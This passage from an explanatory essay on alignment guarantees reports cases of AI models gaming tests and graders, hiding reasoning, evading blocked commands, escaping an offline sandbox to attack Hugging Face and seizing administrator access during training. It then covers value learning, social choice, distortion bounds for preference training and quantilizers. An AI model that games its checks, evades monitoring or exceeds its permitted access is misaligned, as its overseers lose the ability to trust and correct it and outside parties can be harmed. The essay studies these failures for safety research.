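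Earlier models responded less to such instructions. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 tests, in which models reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" didn't change that rate, and asking models to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Kouremetis used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer models obey better.

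All five models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks broke the stated rules at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but others considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

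OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this more directly, in work that Rogero summarises. They trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each prefer. When human instructions conflicted with the grading algorithm's preferences, o3 strongly favoured the algorithm, and this tendency grew as training progressed. Stating human wishes more clearly wouldn't fix a system that has learned to prioritise its score.

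### Cheating during training

Successful cheating in a test spoils one result, but during reinforcement learning it also earns a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely.

Rogero collects several such cases from leading developers. When the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked some of the commands its coding agents used to reach GitHub, where solutions are often available, the agents tried other commands. OpenAI models in training wrote plans to make a checking function always return "true". The first loophole was in the environment and the second was in the grader. The OpenAI models called their plans hacks and fudges in their notes, so they apparently knew that these weren't real solutions.

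In a longer case that came to light in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when a system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

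These are individual cases, so they don't give a rate per training run. But they show that Skalse and colleagues' worry that training may find policies nobody listed in advance applies to commercial systems as well as simulated robots.

Reward hacking can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the original task. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a test that used only chats would have missed it. Penalising models for suspicious reasoning can also teach them to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

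### Why the rates disagree

Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. That is a share of all records, while the 37.1% is a share of passes, but this difference can't account for such a large gap. The choice of models, their internet access and the detection method can all change the result. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't absolute claims about any model. To make detection more reliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect automatically. This works well for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

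The choice of scenario matters at least as much. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, yet its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used the engine in every chess game until Hoang changed the prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies that found they generally do, though each had one developer's models as an exception, and one study that found the opposite. AISI found no clear trend.

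The rate of exploitation can fall for several reasons. In Thaman's benchmark, changes to the environment alone cut it by 88%. Developers who patch the loopholes in a familiar test may produce the same improvement without making their systems more honest elsewhere. Better training can also lower the rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests.

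Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models tested by OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose worsened them. The misbehavior rate measured in tests can therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without data from real use.

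Rates for single agents may also be wrong for groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The loophole was in the grader, which the agents learned would accept any work that passed the visible tests. That wording leaves some doubt about what was intended. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since most agents copied one even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Because one cheat makes others more likely, the rule of three can't be applied as if each agent in such a group were an independent test.

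### A low rate can hide a large loss

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face instead of solving the hacking challenge they had been given. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Faisal reports that the agents escaped an offline test environment and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The loophole was in the environment. Because the environment was supposed to be offline, it was fairly clear that attacking outside companies wasn't part of the task. A cheating rate would count each run in this attack the same as a run in which an agent looked up one answer.

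*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and records their severity. Of these reports, 40.7% describe no real damage and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted a database than about one that worked normally. The total number of uses is also unknown, so the probability of harm per use can't be calculated from these reports.

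Without that probability, we can't convert a cheating rate into a gain-loss ratio. Suppose an honest run creates 1 unit of value. One system cheats in half its runs, and each cheat loses 0.5 units. Its expected gain per run is 0.5 and its expected loss is 0.25, a ratio of 2. A second system cheats in 0.8% of its runs. One in 1,000 of those cheats destroys 100,000 units, and the rest lose nothing. Its expected gain is 0.992 and its expected loss is 0.8, a ratio of 1.24. The second system would look far better in a table of cheating rates, even though its ratio is worse. Its disasters happen once in 125,000 runs on average, so a test of 125 runs would almost certainly miss them.

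## Can human values be learned well enough to guarantee a share of the achievable value?

The calculations of gains and losses so far have assumed that true value is known. The junction's table, for example, simply lists 0.9 for a smooth passage and 0 for a crash. A proof about a real system needs such numbers too, and the natural way to get them is to study what people choose. But a person's choices can be consistent with more than one set of values, and different people value different things. With an added assumption about how people choose, some training methods can still guarantee a fixed share of the best achievable average value.

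### The same choices can come from opposite values

Suppose an office worker always takes whichever lunch is at the front of the counter, which is sometimes salad and sometimes cake. An AI assistant has watched for years and can predict every choice. Now it has to order lunch for the worker. Here are four explanations of what it has seen:

| What the worker values | How the worker chooses | What the assistant should order |
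|---|---|---|
| Salad | Takes the front item out of habit | Salad |
| Cake | Takes the front item out of habit | Cake |
| Whatever is at the front | Picks the most valued item | The front item |
| Whatever is at the back | Picks the least valued item | The back item |

All four predict the same behaviour but call for different lunches. Watching for longer won't help, because the assistant's predictions are already perfect.

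*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is simply that a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, like the habit in the first two rows.

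Because of this ambiguity, for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function fits the observed behaviour and makes the policy fall short of the best achievable value by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If the worker values one lunch at 1 and the other at −1, but the assistant can't tell which is which, ordering the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever lunch the worker wants, and no other policy has a smaller average loss in the worst case.

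Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior, which favours explanations that short computer programs can produce, doesn't solve the problem. The explanations in the last two rows are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart with both the values and the planner reversed, and the counterpart's program is only slightly longer.

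They argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is usually more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to separate bias from preference in every such price.

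Values may still be learnable. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people seldom choose what they like least, which excludes the last row. Another might be that people usually mean what they say, so a complaint about eating too much cake is evidence for the first row. A proof about human value has to state assumptions like these, because no amount of data can replace them.

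### One objective for many people

When a system serves many people, the usual target is their average utility. The main justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society's objective must be the sum of individual utilities. For a fixed population, the sum ranks outcomes in the same order as the average. The theorem doesn't determine how to put two people's utilities on the same scale.

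Without a common scale, majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no score can agree with every majority. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks AI systems may be able to escape Arrow's theorem, partly because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's.

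Eckersley considers another group of theorems harder to avoid. They concern actions that change how many people exist. One of the simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses a chain of populations like this one, where the numbers measure each person's wellbeing:

| Population | Why it seems at least as good as the row above | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | | 100,000 | 100 |
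| 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | The first 1,000 gain, and the added lives are worth living | 200,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 people at 2 | Equality improves and the total stays the same | 200,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 people at 3 | Everyone gains | 300,000 | 3 |

If every step is right, a population of 100,000 people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 very happy people. Many people reject that conclusion, and Arrhenius's remaining condition rules it out. No complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four conditions. An objective that maximises total wellbeing accepts the conclusion, while one that maximises average wellbeing rejects the second row.

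A chatbot that helps with tax returns will rarely face this problem. But Eckersley points out that hospitals already trade length of life, quality of life and fertility against each other, and that software increasingly supports such decisions. The theorem still applies when the objective is learned from people, because it covers every complete ranking, including one that a neural network has learned.

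Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly against any fixed objective, including written principles and learned models of preferences. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And a powerful system changes the world that its values were meant for. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent at a time when that simply means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" now has two meanings, and the people rating the answers can't tell which one they are rewarding. Spizzirri thinks regular retraining only creates a moving version of the same problem.

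The argument depends on Berlin's view of values, which is influential but disputed. It also concerns a very ambitious goal, a system that keeps the same commitments however its abilities and surroundings change. Spizzirri describes the result as a "ceiling, not a condemnation" and accepts that present methods have great practical value. The example of transparency suggests that a guarantee about human values should be time-limited, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

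### Can an objective leave some questions open?

Eckersley's own answer is to use a *partial ordering*, which can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving one pair unranked isn't enough in Arrhenius's chain. If only the first and last rows are left unranked, the other three steps still imply that the last row is better. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle have to stay open.

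Another option is for the system to spread its doubt across the conditions by assigning probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of Arrhenius's four conditions, so the four probabilities of a violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or more.

A system with an incomplete objective still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for supervision, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. Spizzirri objects that choosing one option brings back the weighing of values that the partial ordering was meant to avoid. A careless system could also do harm through a series of such choices. If A is better than C but neither is ranked against B, the system might move from A to B and then from B to C, though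 its ordering forbids neither move.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by proving a weaker claim. They could list the objectives that reasonable people hold and show that the system does better than the baseline under each one. Any sane objective for the railway junction ranks a crash last, so engineers don't have to settle population ethics to prove that the trains won't crash. They could also assume a fixed population, a fixed set of options and a fixed way that choices reveal values, as the best guarantees about learned preferences do.

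### What share of the best average can a method promise?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider one prompt, a finite list of possible answers and a population of users. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. The training method has access only to users' choices between pairs of answers, not to their utilities. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 4 means that it guarantees only a quarter of it.

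Their normative assumption is that users choose noisily but tend to pick what they value more. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a user whose utilities for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The parameter β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 users choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the answer they value more.

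The noise reveals how strongly people feel. If one user compared the same two answers many times, independently, the difference in utility could be worked out from the proportion of wins. But in training, each user may compare only one pair, and the method uses only the total across all users. The probability also levels off as the difference grows. At β = 5, a difference of 0.5 gives the better answer a 92% chance of winning, and a difference of 1 raises that only to 99.3%. A user with a very strong preference therefore affects the total only a little more than a user with a fairly strong one.

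This can hide the best answer completely. Suppose β = 5, and about 20% of users have a utility of 1 for answer a and 0 for every other answer. The rest have a utility of 0 for answer a and 0.1 for every other answer. The few strong preferences for answer a offset the many weak preferences against it, so the votes split 50–50 between every pair of answers. Answer a has an average utility of 0.199, and every other answer has 0.080. If there are a thousand answers, a method that uses only the votes can do no better than choosing at random, and it will almost certainly not choose answer a. The best average utility is then about 2.5 times the average utility the method achieves.

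Making the weak preferences weaker still, while adjusting the size of the two groups, gives the general lower bound. When there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.1 | Lower bound on distortion | Largest share of the best average that a method can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
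| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 10.00 | 10% |

More reliable choices give a worse guarantee because when people always pick the answer they value more, their choices show the order of their preferences but not their strength. The table assumes unlimited data, however. When β is small, each choice is nearly random, so the method needs many more comparisons to get close to these figures.

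The bound holds for every method when each user makes one comparison. When users make two or more, it still holds for any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer. The two main methods that Gölz and colleagues study meet this condition.

### Why Nash learning meets the bound

One of these methods, *Nash learning from human feedback*, treats training as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the player whose policy gives the answer users prefer wins. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if policies can randomise, because the game is the same for both players and each can therefore guarantee at least even odds of winning. In the circular vote between A, B and C, this policy picks each option a third of the time.

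Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning exactly matches the lower bound. At β = 5 the argument runs as follows:

1. If an answer has utility u for a user and another has utility v, the user's probability of preferring the first exceeds 50% by at most 1.25u − 0.493v. The number 1.25 is the slope of the probability curve where the utilities are equal, and 0.493 is how far the probability rises above 50% when the difference is 1.
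2. Averaging over users and answers gives the same inequality for two policies, with their average utilities in place of u and v.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. So 1.25 times the Nash policy's average, minus 0.493 times the best average, must be at least 0.
4. The Nash policy's average is therefore at least 0.493/1.25, or about 39%, of the best.

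Developers usually limit how far a trained chatbot can move from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The proof still holds under such a limit, provided the comparison is with the best policy that also obeys it.

### Why standard training can do much worse

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback gives each answer a single score, as if all the comparisons came from one typical user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, at least with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, these scores rank answers by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. If there is no limit on how far the trained system can move from the original model, its distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's. At β = 5 this bound is about 6.4, so the system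 still guarantees about 16% of the best average.

If KL divergence is limited, the loss can grow exponentially with β. The following example at β = 5 adapts Gölz and colleagues' proof.

| Answer | Utility for 97.5% of users | Utility for 2.5% of users | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | |

Suppose the data contain thousands of comparisons with c for every direct comparison between a and b. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how they do against c, and b does slightly better because a few users strongly prefer it. This wouldn't matter if the trained system could produce c freely, because c has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But if the original model almost never produces c, the limit on KL divergence can stop the trained system from producing it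 often. The system then has to choose mainly between a and b, and it picks b, which is nearly eight times worse.

Nash learning uses the direct comparison, which *a* wins 71% of the time, so it picks *a*. In a similar example at β = 10, standard training does 500 times worse than the best policy, while Nash learning never does more than about 5 times worse. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, is equivalent to standard training in this analysis.

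Haghtalab later co-wrote a partial defence of standard training, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and others. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the original model tends to give. In the example, c appears in almost every comparison but the original model hardly ever produces it. A version of standard training that caps the scores has a distortion roughly proportional to β × B in a typical case, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning, although the constant may be larger. The paper concludes that standard training doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

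Both papers can be right, since the later one doesn't dispute the examples in the earlier one. Together they suggest a practical remedy: collecting comparisons between answers the model is likely to give. But the lower bound still holds even with a perfect match, so at β = 5 standard training can't guarantee more than 39% either.

### Can more information improve the guarantee?

Some users can get very little even when the average is high. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to many groups, such as beginners, doctors and French speakers. One person can belong to several groups, so training a separate system for each group wouldn't work. Their method instead learns a single policy that takes users' memberships into account. Every group gets at least the same share of its own best average that Nash learning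 guarantees for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it increases as the smallest group shrinks.

If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the system is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, so it received about 93% of its best average. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28 and received about 78%. The improvement depends on naming the groups in advance and knowing who belongs to them. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the original lower bound still applies.

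Asking each person more questions can also help. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is sharply divided. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of user and how common each is, under certain assumptions about how their preferences are structured.

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead assumes that people rank all the options without noise, and that utility is a weighted sum of d features. The best possible distortion then grows in proportion to the square root of d if the method can randomise, and at least as fast as d² if it can't. These bounds don't depend on β, but they get worse as the number of features increases.

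Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has compared. The distortion theorems avoid this problem by giving each answer its own score, but a real model uses the same parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when scores are a weighted sum of features, training can rank one answer above another even though every user prefers the second. This happens because training fits the comparisons that most affect overall accuracy and may get others wrong as a result. A guarantee of 39% for an ideal method therefore doesn't automatically apply to a trained network.

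### A share of the best is not a net gain

Like the one-line guarantee, a guarantee of 39% of the best average utility still allows the new system to be worse than the one it replaces. If the best policy has an average utility of 0.9 and the present system has 0.5, the new system could achieve only 0.36. At β = 5, an improvement is guaranteed only if the best policy's average utility is more than 2.53 times the present system's.

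Asking users to compare the new system directly with the present one seems like an obvious solution. But the hidden preferences in the earlier example cause trouble here as well:

| Population at β = 5 | Average gain | Average loss | Gain-loss ratio | Votes for the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% gain 1 each, 80% lose 0.1 each | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 20% lose 1 each, 80% gain 0.1 each | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.4 | 50% |

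The votes are identical, but one population gains overall and the other loses. (The shares are rounded, and the ratios count each person's gain or loss before any netting.)

A large enough majority for the new system would prove that users gain on average. At β = 5, the true win rate must exceed 63.3%, the highest share of votes the new system can win if users break even or lose overall. It wins that share when about 26% of users lose 1 each and the rest gain 0.35 each, so that gains and losses cancel. As β grows, the threshold approaches 100%, because 99% of users might prefer the new system by a tiny amount while 1% lose everything.

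This proof depends on utilities staying between 0 and 1, so that nobody can lose more than 1. Ge and colleagues show why distortion needs some such limit. Without one, a voter with an enormous utility for an option that everyone else ranks lower could outweigh all the others. A method that always picks a single winner then couldn't guarantee any share of the best total, and with many voters a randomised method could do no better than picking an option at random. But the limit also means that a ruined life can count for no more than the difference between someone's best and worst options. A distortion guarantee for a chatbot's answers therefore doesn't protect against a rare disaster whose harm exceeds the limit.

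Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat harm more directly. They measure each person's welfare relative to a coin toss between the available options, so anyone the system serves worse than chance has negative welfare. They show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and test this on preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and other choices. This is closer to a proof that benefits exceed harms, but the analysis assumes everyone's preferences are known. A coin toss is also a low baseline when a competent doctor currently makes the decision.

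### How much communication does agreement take?

People and AI systems could also keep talking until they agree about what matters. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much they would have to say. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when their expectations for each objective differ by no more than ε, with high probability. In the worst case, they need at least on the order of

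M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many values take twice as much communication, and twice as many agents take four times as much. The final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, stresses that no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid this cost.

The bound is small for moderate numbers. With 1,000 values, 10 agents and an ε of 0.001, the formula gives about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. The bound becomes impractically large when the number of values, M, is enormous. If people had a separate value for every setting of a junction with 100 switches, M would be about 10^30, but human values are probably not that disconnected from one another.

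Nayebi also proves bounds that grow with the number of situations the values depend on, under assumptions about communication between the agents that Nayebi considers natural. These bounds are more worrying in practice because that number often grows exponentially with the size of a problem. Agents with limited computing power can do far worse still, especially when rare events matter. In one example, reaching agreement takes more resources than there are atoms in the observable universe.

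In a summary for general readers, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many situations. The theorems support only the weaker claim that limited communication must sometimes leave disagreements about rare situations. Whether a system finds and exploits those disagreements depends on how hard it optimises. Even agreement wouldn't prove that a system does good, because all the agents could share the same mistake.

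Nayebi advises aligning systems to a few values suited to each task, and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The developers of a coding assistant, for example, need it to write working, well-documented code, and don't have to solve ethics first. For systems in general, Nayebi proposes a short list of objectives centred on letting people correct or shut down the system.

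## Can limiting optimisation cap the loss?

If engineers can't remove every mismatch between a system's objective and what people want, they can still limit how hard the system searches for high scores. The system will then find fewer loopholes, but also fewer good ideas.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* introduces it with a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A maximiser picks whichever action has the highest expected winnings, however strange. Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, ranks a range of ordinary actions by expected winnings and picks at random from those near the top.

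### A cap on every action

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, such as the actions a human trader might take, each with its probability. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the trader. As q approaches zero, it tends to pick the highest-scoring action the trader might ever take.

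Suppose the proxy measures an action's benefit correctly but ignores a hidden cost, which is never negative. True value is then measured benefit minus hidden cost. Let C be the average hidden cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. The quantilizer divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction by q, and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
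2. The expected hidden cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost. Since no cost is negative, making every action at most 1/q times as likely makes the sum at most 1/q times as large.
3. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most C/q, and expected true value is at least the average measured benefit of the top fraction minus C/q.

Here is the result for C = 0.2:

| Fraction q | Average measured benefit | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
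|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | −12 |

If doing nothing has a value of zero, the second row proves that the system does more good than harm. Its gain-loss ratio is at least 2.5 when benefits and harms are counted separately. The third row gives no useful guarantee. The system might still do very well, but if all the hidden harm lies in the top 1% of actions, it would lose 12 on average.

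The engineers only need a limit on the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, which they can study before building anything. They don't have to know which actions have hidden costs. If the only hidden cost is a disaster that destroys 500 units of value, C is at most 0.2 as long as ordinary behaviour causes the disaster no more than once in 2,500 actions. By the rule of three, about 7,500 independent human actions without a disaster would support that limit.

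No other method has a better guarantee of this kind. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the expected cost exceeds C/q. Among methods that keep every action within that limit, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows until the total reaches 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some popular compromises between imitation and optimisation lack any such guarantee. For example, a system that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and human-likeness might make a very rare action certain, multiplying its probability by millions.

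Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, has a similar guarantee. It can choose an action only if that action appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's base probability. The expected hidden cost of best-of-n sampling is therefore at most nC, so taking the best of ten samples has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 10%.

### Is ordinary behaviour safe?

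Everything depends on C. A quantilizer that imitates reckless traders may be ten times as reckless as they are.

Keeping a system close to its usual behaviour doesn't help if the worst mistake is already part of that behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a small example, in which the base policy has an average true reward of 0.31 and two proxies each overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The first proxy overrates rare outputs. A system that could adjust only one parameter, within a fixed budget, reached a true reward of 0.60 on this proxy, while a more flexible optimiser under strong pressure ended at 0.40. The second proxy overrates an output that the base policy already produces often. With this proxy, the limited system's true reward fell to 0.04 while its proxy score rose to 0.87.

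Ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits, and these can conceal hidden losses. Carey covers this case by allowing the hidden part of an action's value to be anything up to a limit c. If the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average measured benefit minus

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With q = 10%, k = 0.2 and c = 0, this gives 5 − 2 = 3, as before. With c = 0.5, it gives 5 − 2 − 4.5 = −1.5. In the worst case, nine-tenths of ordinary actions each have a hidden benefit of 0.5 and the top tenth have an average hidden loss of 6.5, which makes an average hidden loss of only 0.2 across all actions. The quantilizer picks only from the top tenth, so it takes on the loss of 6.5 without the benefits that offset it. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low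 expected utility. For example, if a trader's small decisions eventually help some people a lot and hurt others just as much, the trader may do no harm on average, but a quantilizer might cause the harm without the benefit.

The base distribution also has to contain some variety. Suppose it is a very good model of one trader and gives a particular action a 99% probability. A quantilizer with q = 10% will still take that action at least 90% of the time, because the alternatives make up only 1% of the distribution and so at most a tenth of the top 10%. The quantilizer is then about as safe as the trader but performs hardly any better.

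Carey works out which method has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden part of true value:

| Hidden part of true value | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited above, unlimited below | Quantilizer |
| Limited below, unlimited above | Pure imitation or pure optimisation |
| Unlimited both ways | Pure imitation |

In the second case, an optimiser can lose no more than the lower limit, so being cautious helps little. In the third case, hidden benefits could conceal a loss of any size, and any departure from the base distribution could make that loss more likely.

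Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using recordings of human play. In the pinball game, an optimiser can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table for ever. The quantilizers beat the optimiser on true reward in all three tasks, although the theory didn't guarantee this for any of them. Its assumptions held only in pinball, and its theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 1% was much better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two tasks. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

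### One action or a whole plan?

A cap on each action may not protect against a sequence of actions. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code. Someone pressing six digits at random has a one in a million chance of opening it. Now suppose a system picks each digit with a 10% quantilizer, and the proxy happens to rank the correct digit first every time. The system opens the safe on every attempt, because making each of the six correct digits ten times as likely makes the full code a million times as likely. In general, if a disaster needs T particular steps, choosing each step with a separate q-quantilizer can make the disaster (1/q)^T times as likely.

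Applying the quantilizer once, to whole six-digit sequences, avoids this. The safe would then open at most once in 100,000 attempts. A system that chooses one step at a time can keep the same cap only by optimising much less at each step. With six steps, q has to be about 68%. With 1,000 steps, it has to be about 99.8%, so the system can discard only the worst 0.2% of actions at each step. On long tasks, the system therefore has little room to improve its choices unless it can compare whole plans.

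The problem goes away if the steps don't affect one another and their harms add up. Each step's expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. These assumptions are reasonable for a system that answers unrelated questions, but not for one that writes a program line by line, because two lines that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together.

Some critics object that a quantilizer is just a maximiser with a limit on the length of its plans. About 1,000 plans can be written in ten bits, so finding the best of them takes about as much selection as picking from the top thousandth of all plans. They argue that if limiting the length of a maximiser's plans doesn't make it safe, quantilizing doesn't either.

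The comparison is fair if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. A maximiser that always picks a plan with base probability q makes that plan 1/q times as likely, so the same bound covers it. But C is then the average loss from plans favoured for being short, and nobody has a good reason to think this is low. A short instruction to run somebody else's program could be disastrous. With a human-like base distribution, people's past behaviour is evidence about C, so the objection is a warning about choosing the wrong base distribution.

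A system that only has to do well enough might also build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution gives very low probability to handing decisions to a maximiser. That condition may hold for a trader, but it is less likely to hold for a programmer, because starting an optimiser is now an ordinary part of writing software.

### Why a KL limit can fail

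Chatbot training usually limits KL divergence, which also keeps the system near a base policy. But KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each of the system's answers has become, so a few answers can become enormously more likely without changing the average much.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this matters when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Roughly, this means that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the score and stays within the limit. The construction is simple:

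1. Choose a large number t, and collect all the answers that the proxy overrates by more than t. Let p be their total probability under the base policy.
2. Raise their total probability to c/t, for some fixed number c, and make all other answers slightly less likely.
3. The average error rises by about c or more, because the system makes errors larger than t on a fraction c/t of its answers.
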